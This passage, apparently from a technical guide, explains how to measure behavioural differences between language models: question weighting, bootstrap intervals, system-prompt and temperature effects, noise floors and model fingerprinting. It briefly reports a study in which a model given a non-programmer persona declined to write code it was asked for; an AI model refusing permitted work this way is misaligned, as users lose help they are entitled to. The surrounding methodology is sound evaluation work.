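The customer-service developer has two models and no classifier to train, but the first part of the bound still applies. If the autumn model behaves differently on 2% of customer questions, a random set of fifty has a 36% chance of containing none of the affected questions. The risk of missing the change is higher than that, because even if the set includes an affected question, the change may not be distinguishable from noise.

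### Estimating the weights

Testers seldom know in advance which questions carry signal. Helm and colleagues estimate the weights from a pilot set of questions that several models have answered. They build a matrix with one row per question and one column per pair of models, and fill it with squared distances. Take A and B together with C, the third model from the example of the map, whose average embedding on question 1 was (0.3, 0.9). Suppose also that there is a question 3 on which every difference is half as large as on question 1:

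| | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Every row is a multiple of the top one, so a single direction accounts for the whole matrix, and the weights of the three questions are in the ratio 1 : 0 : 0.25. In real data, noise makes the rows only roughly proportional, but the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple patterns ordered by size, still recovers the main patterns. Helm and colleagues find the steepest drop between consecutive singular values (the sizes of the patterns) and count the patterns before it as the number of directions. Each pattern includes a number for every row, and these numbers give the question weights. They then fit two overlapping bell curves to the weights and treat the questions under the curve nearer zero as orthogonal.

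With only two models, the matrix has a single column, and the estimated weights are just the distances on each question. To learn more, the developer would need other models, perhaps earlier versions of the same model or ones that might replace it.

### Fine-tuned models and retrieval systems

Helm and colleagues tested the method on models whose differences they had created. For the fine-tuning task, they made 100 variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, training each on 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo Answers. Fifty variants had no political material in their fine-tuning data. For the other fifty, 10% to 100% of the questions were on politics and government. The signal questions were 100 political questions from the same site, and the orthogonal ones were 100 trivia questions, filtered to remove words connected with any of the training topics.

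In the retrieval task, the system looked up relevant documents and gave them to the model with the question. The task used 120 configurations of another small model, ministral-8b, each acting as a support assistant for an invented company. Sixty configurations could look up only public documents. Of the other sixty, twenty could also look up restricted documents on finance, twenty could look up those on personnel, and twenty could look up both. The signal questions were about internal details, such as revenue projections and salary bands, and the orthogonal questions were about products and other public matters.

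In both tasks the models answered at temperature 0, and a classifier tried to tell the two halves of the collection apart from their positions on the map. Guessing would be right half the time. With signal questions, the classifier's accuracy was as follows:

| Signal questions asked | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning task | 70% | 78% | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| Retrieval task | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

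The estimated weights matched the intended division into signal and orthogonal questions only moderately well, at about 70% in both tasks, where chance would be 50%, but they were still useful. Whatever the number of questions, those with high estimated weights gave fewer errors than a random mixture, which gave no more errors than those with low weights. The same order appeared in a further task on system prompts. On the retrieval task, ten questions with high weights brought the error close to zero, while about twenty with low weights left it above 10%. Sets that the researchers chose from their knowledge of the task did better still, so a developer who knows what an update was meant to change should choose questions on that basis.

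Even the questions meant to be orthogonal gave better-than-chance results on every task. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* reports the same finding from an earlier experiment with 50 variants of a Llama 2 model, and offers an explanation. Training on political text changes which words a model tends to use, even in answers on other subjects. Topics also overlap; for example, a question about sport may touch on betting law. In that experiment, ten political questions separated the models about as well as fifty unrelated ones. A tester can thus use unrelated questions to detect that a model has changed, but needs more of them and learns less about where the change lies.

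### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

Bridgeford and Helm's study of simulated US politicians shows how much conclusions about the same models can depend on the questions. They built 99 simulated members of Congress, each combining the model Ministral-8B with a database of one real member's Twitter posts. They used only members who had served continuously from 2016 to 2025 and had posted more than 100 times by early 2018. They questioned the simulated members at 14 time points, at the end of the first and third quarters of each year from 2018 to 2024. For each question, the system retrieved the two most relevant posts the member had written by that date and asked the model to answer as the member. The underlying model never changed, so any real shift in the answers had to come from the posts.

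The researchers asked every simulated member three sets of 100 questions at every time point and collected 25 answers to each question, about 10.4 million in all. One set covered public health, one covered general politics (immigration, the economy, LGBTQ rights and climate change) and one covered sweets and chocolate. If the COVID-19 pandemic changed what members said about health, the change should appear in their answers to the health questions but not in their answers about sweets.

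For each set, Bridgeford and Helm measured how far the members moved on average in each of the 13 intervals between consecutive dates. They then checked whether the largest moves fell near April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, would be 1 if the moves became steadily smaller with distance from that date, and about 0 if their size was unrelated to that distance.

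| Question set | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

A tester who asked only about sweets would have found no sign of the pandemic, and one who asked only about politics would have found a hint at best. The choice of encoder mattered far less. When the researchers repeated a group-level version of the health analysis with four encoders, the sizes of the 13 shifts had rank correlations above 0.99 between encoders.

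The politics result is only weak evidence that nothing happened. With 13 intervals, tau has a standard error of about 0.21 when there is no real relationship, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.34 could easily be chance. The contrast between health and sweets is better supported.

These p-values concern the timing of the shifts. To decide whether one member had moved between two dates, Bridgeford and Helm used their permutation test, which shuffles the member's 50 answers to each question between the dates and keeps the original axes. The test found changes on all three question sets, but in simulations at the 5% level it also found a change in 5 to 10% of cases where there was none. The comparison is slightly biased because the real arrangement of the answers helps to determine the axes, which are not recomputed after each shuffle. With 99 members and 13 intervals there are 1,287 tests per question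 set, so between 64 and 129 of them would detect a change even if no member had changed.

In simulations, using half of the replicates to fix the axes and the other half for the test brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but it reduced power from 83% to 68% with ten replicates per question and from 97% to 94% with fifty. Bridgeford and Helm accepted the inflated rate for the Congress data because avoiding it would have quadrupled the computation required. The inflated rate does not affect the correlations with the pandemic, which use the sizes of the shifts and not whether the individual tests were significant.

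Besides the questions about refunds, the developer can include some that the suspected change should not affect. If the answers to both groups have changed by similar amounts, a general change of style is more likely than a change in how the model handles refunds.

### Real use, benchmarks or selected questions

A random sample of real customer questions suits the developer best, because the distance on such a sample estimates the difference customers will see. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in favour of random sampling, using OpenAI's own traffic. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rates of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rates after release. For comparison, they also used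 real prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had led earlier models to misbehave. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the picked prompts 54% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

Williams and colleagues measured rates rather than distances, but their method's limits also apply here. It predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations, and the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live service, which better prompts would not fix. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. At 1.7 cases per 100,000, a tester would need about 176,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a rare mistake would be serious,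 the developer should write questions that test for it and report the results separately. People without access to real traffic can use public collections of chats. The OpenAI team found that one of these, WildChat, gave weaker but informative predictions.

A developer may want more refund questions than a random sample would contain, and can correct for this with weights. Suppose refunds make up 10% of real use but half of the question set, and the root mean square distance is 0.4 on refunds and 0.1 on everything else. Unweighted, the score is 0.29. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives

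$$\sqrt{0.1\times0.4^2+0.9\times0.1^2}=0.158$$

A broad benchmark bank, such as the 10,000 prompts that Qiao and colleagues put to every model, lets many people compare many models on the same questions. Its average describes typical use only if the bank resembles that use, and exam questions are unlike most messages to a shop. Many benchmark questions also have only one accepted answer, which leaves models little room to differ. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 43% of the variation in answer similarity on mathematical word problems, where the working can take many forms, but under 2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

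Someone who only wants to know whether two models differ can do better by selecting questions that models tend to answer differently. To detect copied system prompts, Chen and colleagues kept the questions on which the original prompt and an unrelated one produced the least similar answers. On MMLU questions held back from the selection, this raised their detector's score from 0.878 to 0.980, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Twenty-five questions with three answers each were enough for reliable detection in most of their tests.

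Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified 94 models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". With two answers per question, accuracy was 81.1% for ten selected questions and 67.5% for ten random ones. With 25 questions the difference was smaller, at 97.1% against 92.7%. Parikh chose the questions using half of each model's answers and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves. Only four of the first ten questions chosen (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile) were the same both times. The advantage of selecting questions is probably smaller for models outside the 94, so a list of "best questions" from one collection of models is not safe to reuse on another.

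Selecting the questions that best separate two models makes the distance overstate their typical difference. Suppose two models are 0.5 apart on ten questions out of a hundred and 0.05 apart on the other ninety. The root mean square is 0.165 over all the questions but 0.5 over those ten. The score is inflated further if the tester uses the same answers to select the questions and to measure the distance, because some questions will have been selected only because of an unusual batch of replies. Measuring with fresh answers removes this extra inflation, but the score on the selected questions will still be about three times the score over all the questions.

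The developer can keep both kinds of question and report a separate score for each. The random sample of customer questions shows how large the difference is in ordinary use, and the selected questions give early warning of any change. A single score for the combined set would not serve either purpose well.

### Per-question distances and an interval

For any question set, the distance on each question, sorted from largest to smallest, is the most useful thing to publish alongside the overall score. In the twelve-question version of the running example, the list would be 0.5 followed by eleven zeros, which readers could not infer from the overall score of 0.144. They can also use the list to recompute the score for a different mixture of questions.

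The score needs an interval as well, because another sample of questions would have given another score. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the questions. For a set of fifty, it works like this:

1. Draw fifty questions at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every question drawn, take all its answers from both models.
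3. Compute the distance.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Step 2 matters because twenty answers to one question are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about other questions. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and follows this rule by resampling all the answers to a prompt as one block. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) likewise keeps the outputs of all models and conditions for a question together, which preserves the pairing between them.

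For A and B on twelve questions, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.25. This width is appropriate because the score depends only on question 1. About 35% of the resamples leave that question out and give a distance of exactly zero, and a few include it three times.

Ten rewordings of "Can I return this?" carry less information than ten different questions, so ordinary resampling of similar questions would make the interval too narrow. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language-model training, used questions built from shared sentence templates and drew templates first, then questions within each template. It had only three or four templates, too few for a dependable interval, so it also reports the simpler interval. The developer could draw topics first, such as refunds, delivery and opening hours, if there are more than a handful of them.

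The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and it depends on the assumption that the questions represent some wider population. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, states this assumption for its 225 scenarios and notes that its intervals leave out the effect of rewording the prompts. Resampling benchmark questions also gives no information about customers' questions. If a tool offers its users a fixed menu of twelve questions, there is no wider population, so the score for those twelve has no question-sampling error.

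The interval also can't be used to tell whether the models differ. Chance alone makes the distance positive on almost every question, so every resample gives a positive score too. Two runs of an unchanged model could produce an interval from 0.08 to 0.11, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a change.

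## System prompts and sampling settings

A model's answers depend on the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the sampling settings, as well as on the questions. A developer can attribute a distance to the models only if all of these match, and even then the distance may differ under another system prompt or other settings.

One sentence in a system prompt can be enough to tell systems apart. Helm and colleagues built 100 systems from one model, mistral-small, by giving each its own four-sentence system prompt. In half the systems, the sentence describing the assistant's values expressed a preference for natural, time-tested approaches, and in the other half it said that the best recommendation depends on the situation. The other three sentences varied within both halves and covered ten fields, such as nutrition and personal finance. At temperature 0, every system answered 100 requests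 for recommendations, such as what to consider when choosing a multivitamin, and 100 factual questions, such as the square root of 144.

In a repeat with the smaller ministral-8b, a classifier told the two halves apart from their answers to the recommendation questions with the following accuracy:

| Questions asked | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 67% | 75% | 87% | 92% | 96% |

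Results for factual questions were worse but still better than guessing, perhaps partly because another model wrote the remaining sentences separately for each half, so the halves may also differ in other ways. With the main encoder, the estimated question weights correctly sorted 71% of the questions into recommendation and factual ones. With two of the three alternative encoders, they correctly sorted 58% and 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

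All 100 systems had the same weights, so every distance between them came from the system prompts.

### Two models under two prompts

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt, a tester can run every model under every prompt, which statisticians call a crossed design. Suppose that each answer gets a single score, for example for how playful it is, and that models A and B each run under a plain prompt and a persona prompt, which assigns the model a character:

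| | Plain prompt | Persona prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B minus A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The models are 1 apart under the plain prompt and 0 apart under the persona, so the model effect, which is the average gap, is 0.5. The persona raises A by 3 and B by 2, so the average prompt effect is 2.5. The interaction is how much the gap between the models changes from one prompt to the other, here 1. A tester who compared A under the plain prompt with B under the persona would get a gap of 3, most of which comes from the prompt.

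The model effect can be zero even when the models differ under every prompt. If B scored 2 under the persona, it would be 1 above A under one prompt and 1 below A under the other. The average gap would be 0, but the distance would be 1 under each prompt. A tester should therefore compute the distance under each prompt before averaging.

Embedded answers have no single score to put in the table, but their distances are enough. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which studies how prompt wording affects models' answers to psychological questionnaires, splits the variation using sums of squared distances. For *N* combinations of model and prompt, with distance $d_{ij}$ between combinations *i* and *j*, the total variation is

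$$SS_T = \frac1N\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2$$

To find the share of the variation due to the prompt, the tester applies the same formula within each prompt separately, adds the results to get $SS_W$, and computes $(SS_T - SS_W)/SS_T$. In the example, $SS_T = 27/4 = 6.75$ and $SS_W = 0.5$, so the prompt accounts for 92.6% of the variation. The same calculation gives 3.7% for the model, and the interaction between prompt and model accounts for the remaining 3.7%. With real answers, part of that remainder would be sampling noise.

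### How much variation comes from the prompt

Two larger studies with crossed designs, both using data from December 2025, reached very different results. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 answers from each model to each wording. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) told seven models to act as a person with low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona, and had them fill in a symptom questionnaire 50 times per condition.

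| Share of variation due to | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas | ADHD self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% | 0.3% |
| Prompt or persona | 36.4% | 4.2% | 92.3% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% | not separated |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% | 6.8% |

The persona dominates the last column because a model told that it has severe symptoms reports severe symptoms. Despite the 0.3%, the models are not interchangeable. Under the moderate persona, their average self-ratings ranged from 15.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22.1 for GPT OSS 120B, on a scale that ends at 36. The analysis had no interaction term, so differences between models that appear only under some personas count towards the 6.8%.

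A persona can also make models less alike, unlike in the invented example, where it made them more alike. When Haase and colleagues told the models that they were the most creative person on the planet, the variance in originality between models was 0.112, compared with 0.037 under the plain request. Grok 4.1 ranked first under this persona and as low as eleventh under other wordings, while Gemini 3 Pro came first or second every time. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports that one leading model, given the persona of a non-programmer for programming tasks, hedged and declined to write code, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so. A comparably capable model from another family hardly changed. This was an incidental observation, and the paper calls for a larger study to confirm it.

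The interaction between model and prompt can also be larger than the model effect. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), nine models answered 497 prompts five times each, and judges rated how useful the answers were. The model accounted for 7.4% of the variation in ratings, the prompt for 44%, the interaction for 24% and differences between repeated answers for 25%. These prompts were different questions rather than different instructions, but the same caution applies because a model's average lead was small compared with its gains and losses on particular prompts.

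There is little evidence on system prompts specifically. Haase and colleagues varied the user's message and used one creative task, and none of these studies measured distances between embedded answers. Their percentages also depend on which prompts the researchers chose, since ten near-identical wordings would make the prompt effect look small. A developer therefore has to measure the effect for their particular tool.

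*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design that the developer could copy. For each question, it calculates three standard deviations: across ten runs of one model with the same prompt, across 30 rewordings of the prompt at temperature 0, and across the average answers of different models. If rewording the prompt changes the answers as much as switching models does, a comparison under one wording is weak evidence of how the models differ in general.

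### Recognising a model behind an unknown system prompt

An outsider who wants to know which model a chatbot runs on can't test candidate models with the same system prompt, because the operator keeps it secret. Researchers' attempts to identify models under these conditions are a practical test of how much of a model's behaviour stays the same when the prompt changes.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies a model by asking questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers in much the same way whatever its configuration. Examples include asking who created the model and making a harmful request, which most models refuse in their own characteristic wording. The researchers trained a classifier on 42 models under many combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and retrieval templates, then tested it on combinations whose parts it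 had not seen. With eight questions, it named the right model 95.3% of the time. A second version was right 81.2% of the time on models that the researchers left out of training and added later as reference examples.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) set harder tests in *AdaptPrint*, with mostly newer models and 18 system prompts, many of them long instructions for real services. They compared LLMmap with the MMD test of Gao and colleagues, ZeroPrint (from *Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) and their own method, AdaptPrint. They used each method to identify the model behind a service. The first test had 27 candidates, with reference answers collected under one general prompt. The second had 12 candidates, and the three older methods had reference answers collected under the other system prompts.

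| Method | General prompt, 27 candidates | Other system prompts, 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| MMD test | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 87.0% |

Collecting reference answers under varied prompts probably helped, but having fewer candidates also helped. AdaptPrint's accuracy rose by 6 points, or by 9 to 16 points when it used only one starting question, even though it kept its neutral prompt in both tests. The MMD test did badly because it often gave many candidates the same score. It is designed to detect any difference between two samples, so a changed system prompt can make even the right model look like a different model.

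To reduce the influence of a service's hidden prompt, AdaptPrint asks the service a question in its field, gives each candidate model the first part of the answer, and compares the candidate's continuation with the rest. Because the shared passage is long, the system prompt has less effect on what follows. Even so, Li and colleagues misidentified about one service in five. Outsiders can often narrow down which model a service uses, but a large distance between two chatbots with unknown prompts is poor evidence that their models differ.

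### Testing the effect of one change

The developer controls the system prompt and can ask the narrower question of whether a particular change, such as a new instruction, alters the answers at all. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test that works the same way for a changed input, system prompt or model.

1. Collect *k* answers before the change, $y_1,\dots,y_k$, and *k* answers after it, $y'_1,\dots,y'_k$.
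2. Embed the answers and compute the cosine similarity *s* of every pair within the first set, and of every pair with one answer from each set:

$$P_0=\{s(y_i,y_j): i<j\},\qquad P_1=\{s(y_i,y'_j)\}$$

3. Measure how much the two collections of similarities differ. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and has a fixed maximum.
4. Run a permutation test, shuffling the 2*k* answers between the two sets and repeating steps 2 and 3 each time.

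If changing the system prompt or sampling settings has no effect, answers from different sets should be about as similar to each other as answers within the first set are. A permutation test of this has to shuffle whole answers between the sets rather than individual similarities, because similarities that share an answer are not independent.

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a medical question, adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to change the answers little and four non-medical roles to change them a lot. With GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect. Of the other four, the comedian and the conference reviewer did, but the child and the robot from the future did not. Smaller models did not show this pattern. For example, Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for three of the medical roles and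 none of the others.

These results depend heavily on the encoder and the distance formula. With GPT-3.5 and the usual encoder, three of the eight roles had a significant effect, but all eight did with each of three other encoders. Changing the formula also changed the count, to two roles with Jensen–Shannon divergence and all eight with energy distance. Energy distance also gave sensible effect sizes, such as 0.14 for the child and 0.01 for the doctor. A non-significant result from the original version is therefore weak evidence that a change had no effect.

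The method can also miss obvious changes, because it never measures similarities within the second set. For example, the model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time might always answer "yes" after a new instruction. Two answers from before the change match half the time, and so do an answer from before and one from after. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are then practically the same, so the test doesn't detect the change. Swapping the two sets reveals it, since the new answers always match each other, and energy distance detects it in either order.

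A significant result shows that the system's answers changed, but the cause is clear only if the tester changed one thing. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) vary only the prompt and hold the model, the inputs and the sampling procedure fixed. They also record the direction of the change, which a distance omits. For example, they record whether a prompt that stresses contradictions makes a model label more pairs of sentences as contradictory.

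### When to fix the system prompt and when to vary it

The customer-service developer should give both models the tool's own system prompt, because customers will only use the model with that prompt. If the tool retrieves documents, the developer should also save the passages retrieved in spring and send the same ones in autumn. Otherwise a new returns policy in the shop's files could look like a change in the model.

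If the developer rewrote the system prompt over the summer and the provider has retired the old model, the developer can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. In the invented example, suppose A is the spring model, B is the autumn model, and the developer replaced the plain prompt with the persona. The tool's score has gone from 0 to 3. Running B with the old prompt gives 1, so changing the model under the old prompt accounts for 1 and changing the prompt accounts for the other 2. Nobody can run A with the new prompt any more, so the developer can't discover that the two models would have agreed under it. Testing a new prompt on the old model is therefore worthwhile while that model is still available.

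Someone who wants to make a general claim about two models, such as a researcher or a company choosing a model for many tools, should use several system prompts. Each question goes to both models under each prompt, and every combination of prompt and question counts as one row in the distance formula. In the invented example the root mean square over the two prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2+0^2}{2}} = 0.707$$

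The separate distances, 1 and 0, should appear next to the combined distance of 0.707, which is not the distance under either prompt. The prompts should resemble those the claim is about. The bootstrap should resample prompts as well as questions, because a test with two hundred questions and two system prompts still samples only two prompts.

An empty system prompt is also a test condition, and results under it can be unstable. In the ADHD study, self-ratings without a persona had a standard deviation of 6.28 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

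### Temperature

Temperature can interact with the model just as a system prompt can. Many testers set it to 0 to remove randomness, but this can either hide a difference or exaggerate it. Suppose two models choose between the same two tokens. In the first case both prefer the same token, with score gaps of 1 and 3. In the second they lean in opposite directions, each by only 0.1. The temperature formula gives these probabilities for the first token:

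| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, different strength | 73% and 95% | 100% and 100% |
| Slight, opposite preferences | 52% and 48% | 100% and 0% |

At temperature 0, a difference of 22 percentage points disappears in the first case, and a 5-point difference becomes total disagreement in the second. A tool that runs at temperature 0.7 therefore needs a comparison at 0.7, with enough replicates to account for the randomness.

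For a general comparison, using the same temperature for both models is not obviously fairer than using each provider's default. Haase and colleagues chose the defaults because a given temperature affects models differently and most users get the defaults. The drawback is that their "model" effect includes the effect of the default settings. A tester who needs to separate the model's effect from that of its settings can run each model at the same two or three temperatures.

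Comparing saved answers generated at different temperatures is risky. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's output text to identify the software and hardware serving it. The method's accuracy stayed at about 99.7% with application-specific system prompts, which it first extracted, but fell substantially when its training data did not include the temperature in use.

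### Output length

The length of an answer depends partly on the model's behaviour and partly on the token limit, which should match the tool's limit. Helm and colleagues stopped every answer at 128 tokens, which is reasonable for short recommendations but would hide any differences that appear later in a long reply.

Below that limit, models differ in how much they write, and this can dominate a similarity score. AdaptPrint did poorly on one model, mimo-v2.5, because its answers were often much longer than the others'. Part of the method's score is the number of short word sequences that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either, so extra text lowers the score even when the content matches. When Li and colleagues divided by the number of sequences in the target's answer alone, the method identified mimo-v2.5 in 13 of 18 cases, but making the same change for every model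 cut overall accuracy from 80.6% to 32.4%.

Haase and colleagues statistically adjusted originality scores for length because longer ideas tended to score higher. After the adjustment, Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place and Qwen 3 235B Thinking rose from sixth to third. This adjustment is useful for judging ideas, but it can remove a real difference in behaviour. Customers will notice if the autumn model writes three paragraphs where the spring model wrote one. The developer can report each model's average answer length next to the distance, then add an instruction such as "Answer in about 80 words" for both models and measure again. If the distance nearly vanishes, the models probably differed mainly in length, though the instruction also changes the prompt and may have affected more than length.

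## Measuring how far a model is from itself

The distance between two runs of the same model is almost never zero, even when the questions, system prompt and settings all match. This distance is the noise floor, and a tester must know it to interpret the distance between two different models. For averaged embeddings, the noise floor depends on how much the model's answers vary and how many replicates the tester collects.

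### Why chance adds distance

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the true average embeddings of two models on one question. Averages of *r* real answers miss these values by errors $e_A$ and $e_B$, so the measured difference is $(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(e_A-e_B)$. Its squared length has three parts:

$$\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2 \;+\; 2(\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot(e_A-e_B) \;+\; \lVert e_A-e_B\rVert^2$$

The first part is the true squared distance. The second can be positive or negative, and it averages out to zero. The third is a squared length, so it can never be negative, and chance therefore adds to the squared distance on average. If the answers are independent, the expected size of the third part is the sum of the two models' answer variances, $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$, divided by *r*. Averaging over the questions gives, for the distance *D* that divides by $\sqrt m$,

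$$\mathbb E[D^2]=\Delta^2+\frac{\bar\gamma_A+\bar\gamma_B}{r}$$

where Δ is the true distance and the bars mark averages over the question set. For two runs of one model, Δ is zero and the root-mean-square floor is $\sqrt{2\bar\gamma/r}$.

The same excess appears for each model separately in Acharyya and colleagues' proof of their error bound. Neuroscientists met the problem earlier because they also compare noisy averages. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) derive the formula for patterns of brain activity.

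In the twelve-question version of the running example, A and B are truly 0.144 apart. Suppose each model's answers have a total variance of 0.08 on every question. With four answers per question, chance adds 0.16/4 = 0.04 to the squared distance, and with forty it adds 0.004:

| Answers per question | Noise floor | A–B reading | Reading after subtracting the squared floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.144 |
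| 40 | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.144 |

The two values have to be squared before subtracting, which gives $\sqrt{0.247^2-0.200^2}=0.144$. Subtracting them directly would give 0.047. With four answers per question, about two thirds of the squared reading is noise.

### What subtraction can and cannot repair

The last column gives averages, and a single measurement may differ from them considerably. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that the scatter of a squared distance comes partly from noise alone and partly from a component that grows with the true distance. If the errors in the example are normally distributed and equally large in both of the encoder's coordinates, the corrected squared distance averages 0.021, with a standard deviation of about 0.017 for four answers and 0.004 for forty. With four answers, the corrected value would fall below zero about one time in ten, and two runs of the same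 model would be at least 0.247 apart about one time in twenty.

Asking more questions doesn't change the average floor, but it makes the floor vary less from run to run. With 1,200 questions in the same proportions, of which 100 show the difference, four answers per question would still give a floor of 0.20 and a reading of 0.247. But the distance between two runs of one model would nearly always be between 0.19 and 0.21, so 0.247 would be clearly distinguishable from the floor.

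A negative corrected value has no real square root. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) treats such values as a consequence of using an estimate that is right on average. Anyone who averages many corrected distances should keep the negative ones, because replacing them with zero brings back the upward bias.

To remove the noise bias without estimating the variance, the tester splits each model's answers into two halves, computes the A-minus-B difference separately in each half, multiplies the two differences entry by entry and adds up the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero and the sum estimates the true squared distance. Diedrichsen and colleagues apply this method to all pairs of separate batches. With only two batches, the scatter from noise alone is twice as large as in the uncorrected distance, but this excess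 soon shrinks as batches are added. According to *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026), the method does not remove the noise bias from correlation distance in the same way.

Correction matters most when some models' answers vary more than others'. Suppose the developer collects four answers per question from two candidate replacements, both truly 0.144 from the spring model. If one has an answer variance of 0.08 and the other 0.32, their expected uncorrected distances are 0.247 and 0.348. The second looks 40% further away, although its average answers are no further off. Its greater variability may be a good reason to reject it, but energy distance measures that better. Diedrichsen and colleagues produced a similar distortion with simulated data that contained only noise, slightly correlated between neighbouring conditions. Uncorrected distances favoured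 one of two equally unsupported theories in about 77% of simulations, while corrected distances favoured each equally often.

### Running the self-comparison

The formula predicts the floor, but a tester should also measure it:

1. Put the question set to the model, with the number of replicates and the settings planned for the real comparison.
2. Collect a second batch from the same model in a fresh run. If the real comparison spans days or weeks, leave a similar gap between the batches.
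3. Compute the distance between the batches with the same encoder and the same formula.
4. Repeat with further batches to learn how much the floor varies. Five batches give ten pairs, though the pairs overlap and so carry less information than ten separate measurements.
5. Do the same for the other model and average the two squared floors. One is $2\bar\gamma_A/r$ and the other $2\bar\gamma_B/r$, so their average is exactly the amount that chance adds to the A–B comparison.

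By autumn the customer-service developer may no longer be able to run the spring model. Randomly splitting the twenty saved answers to each question into two sets of ten still gives a floor, but for ten replicates instead of twenty. The square of that floor is twice as large as it would be for twenty, so the developer has to halve the squared value. If all twenty answers came from one afternoon, the split also can't show variation between days. It is better to collect the spring answers in several sessions while the model is still available.

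The spread of the replicates within each question gives a second, usually more precise estimate of the floor. Wang (2025) illustrates this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* with simulated right-or-wrong scores for 100 questions and five runs. The noise estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate made question by question. The question-by-question method assumes that chance acts separately on each question, so it misses anything that shifts a whole run.

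Comparing the two estimates can expose such a shift. In the running example, the spread within questions predicts a floor of 0.063 with forty replicates. If batches from Monday and Thursday were 0.12 apart, the unexplained part would be $\sqrt{0.12^2-0.063^2}$, or about 0.10. Something would have moved many answers together between the two days, and collecting more answers on either day would not remove that part of the distance.

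### A month of self-comparisons

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured self-differences over 30 days in September and October 2026. Five chatbot configurations scored the long-term effect of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day, each time in a fresh chat. The measure is the average absolute difference between two scores for the same action:

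| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day (Claude and Gemini) | 0.27–0.39 |
| Same configuration, same day (Mistral) | 0.55 |
| Two effort settings of Claude Opus 5, same day | 0.38 |
| Other pairs of configurations, same day | 0.67–0.88 |

The two Opus settings differed from each other about as much as each differed from itself, so the distance of 0.38 between them is not evidence that the effort setting changed the scores. Without the self-comparison, it could have been mistaken for an effect. The other pairs were clearly further apart than chance explains, but their distances of 0.67 and 0.88 still include some noise because the measure compares single scores.

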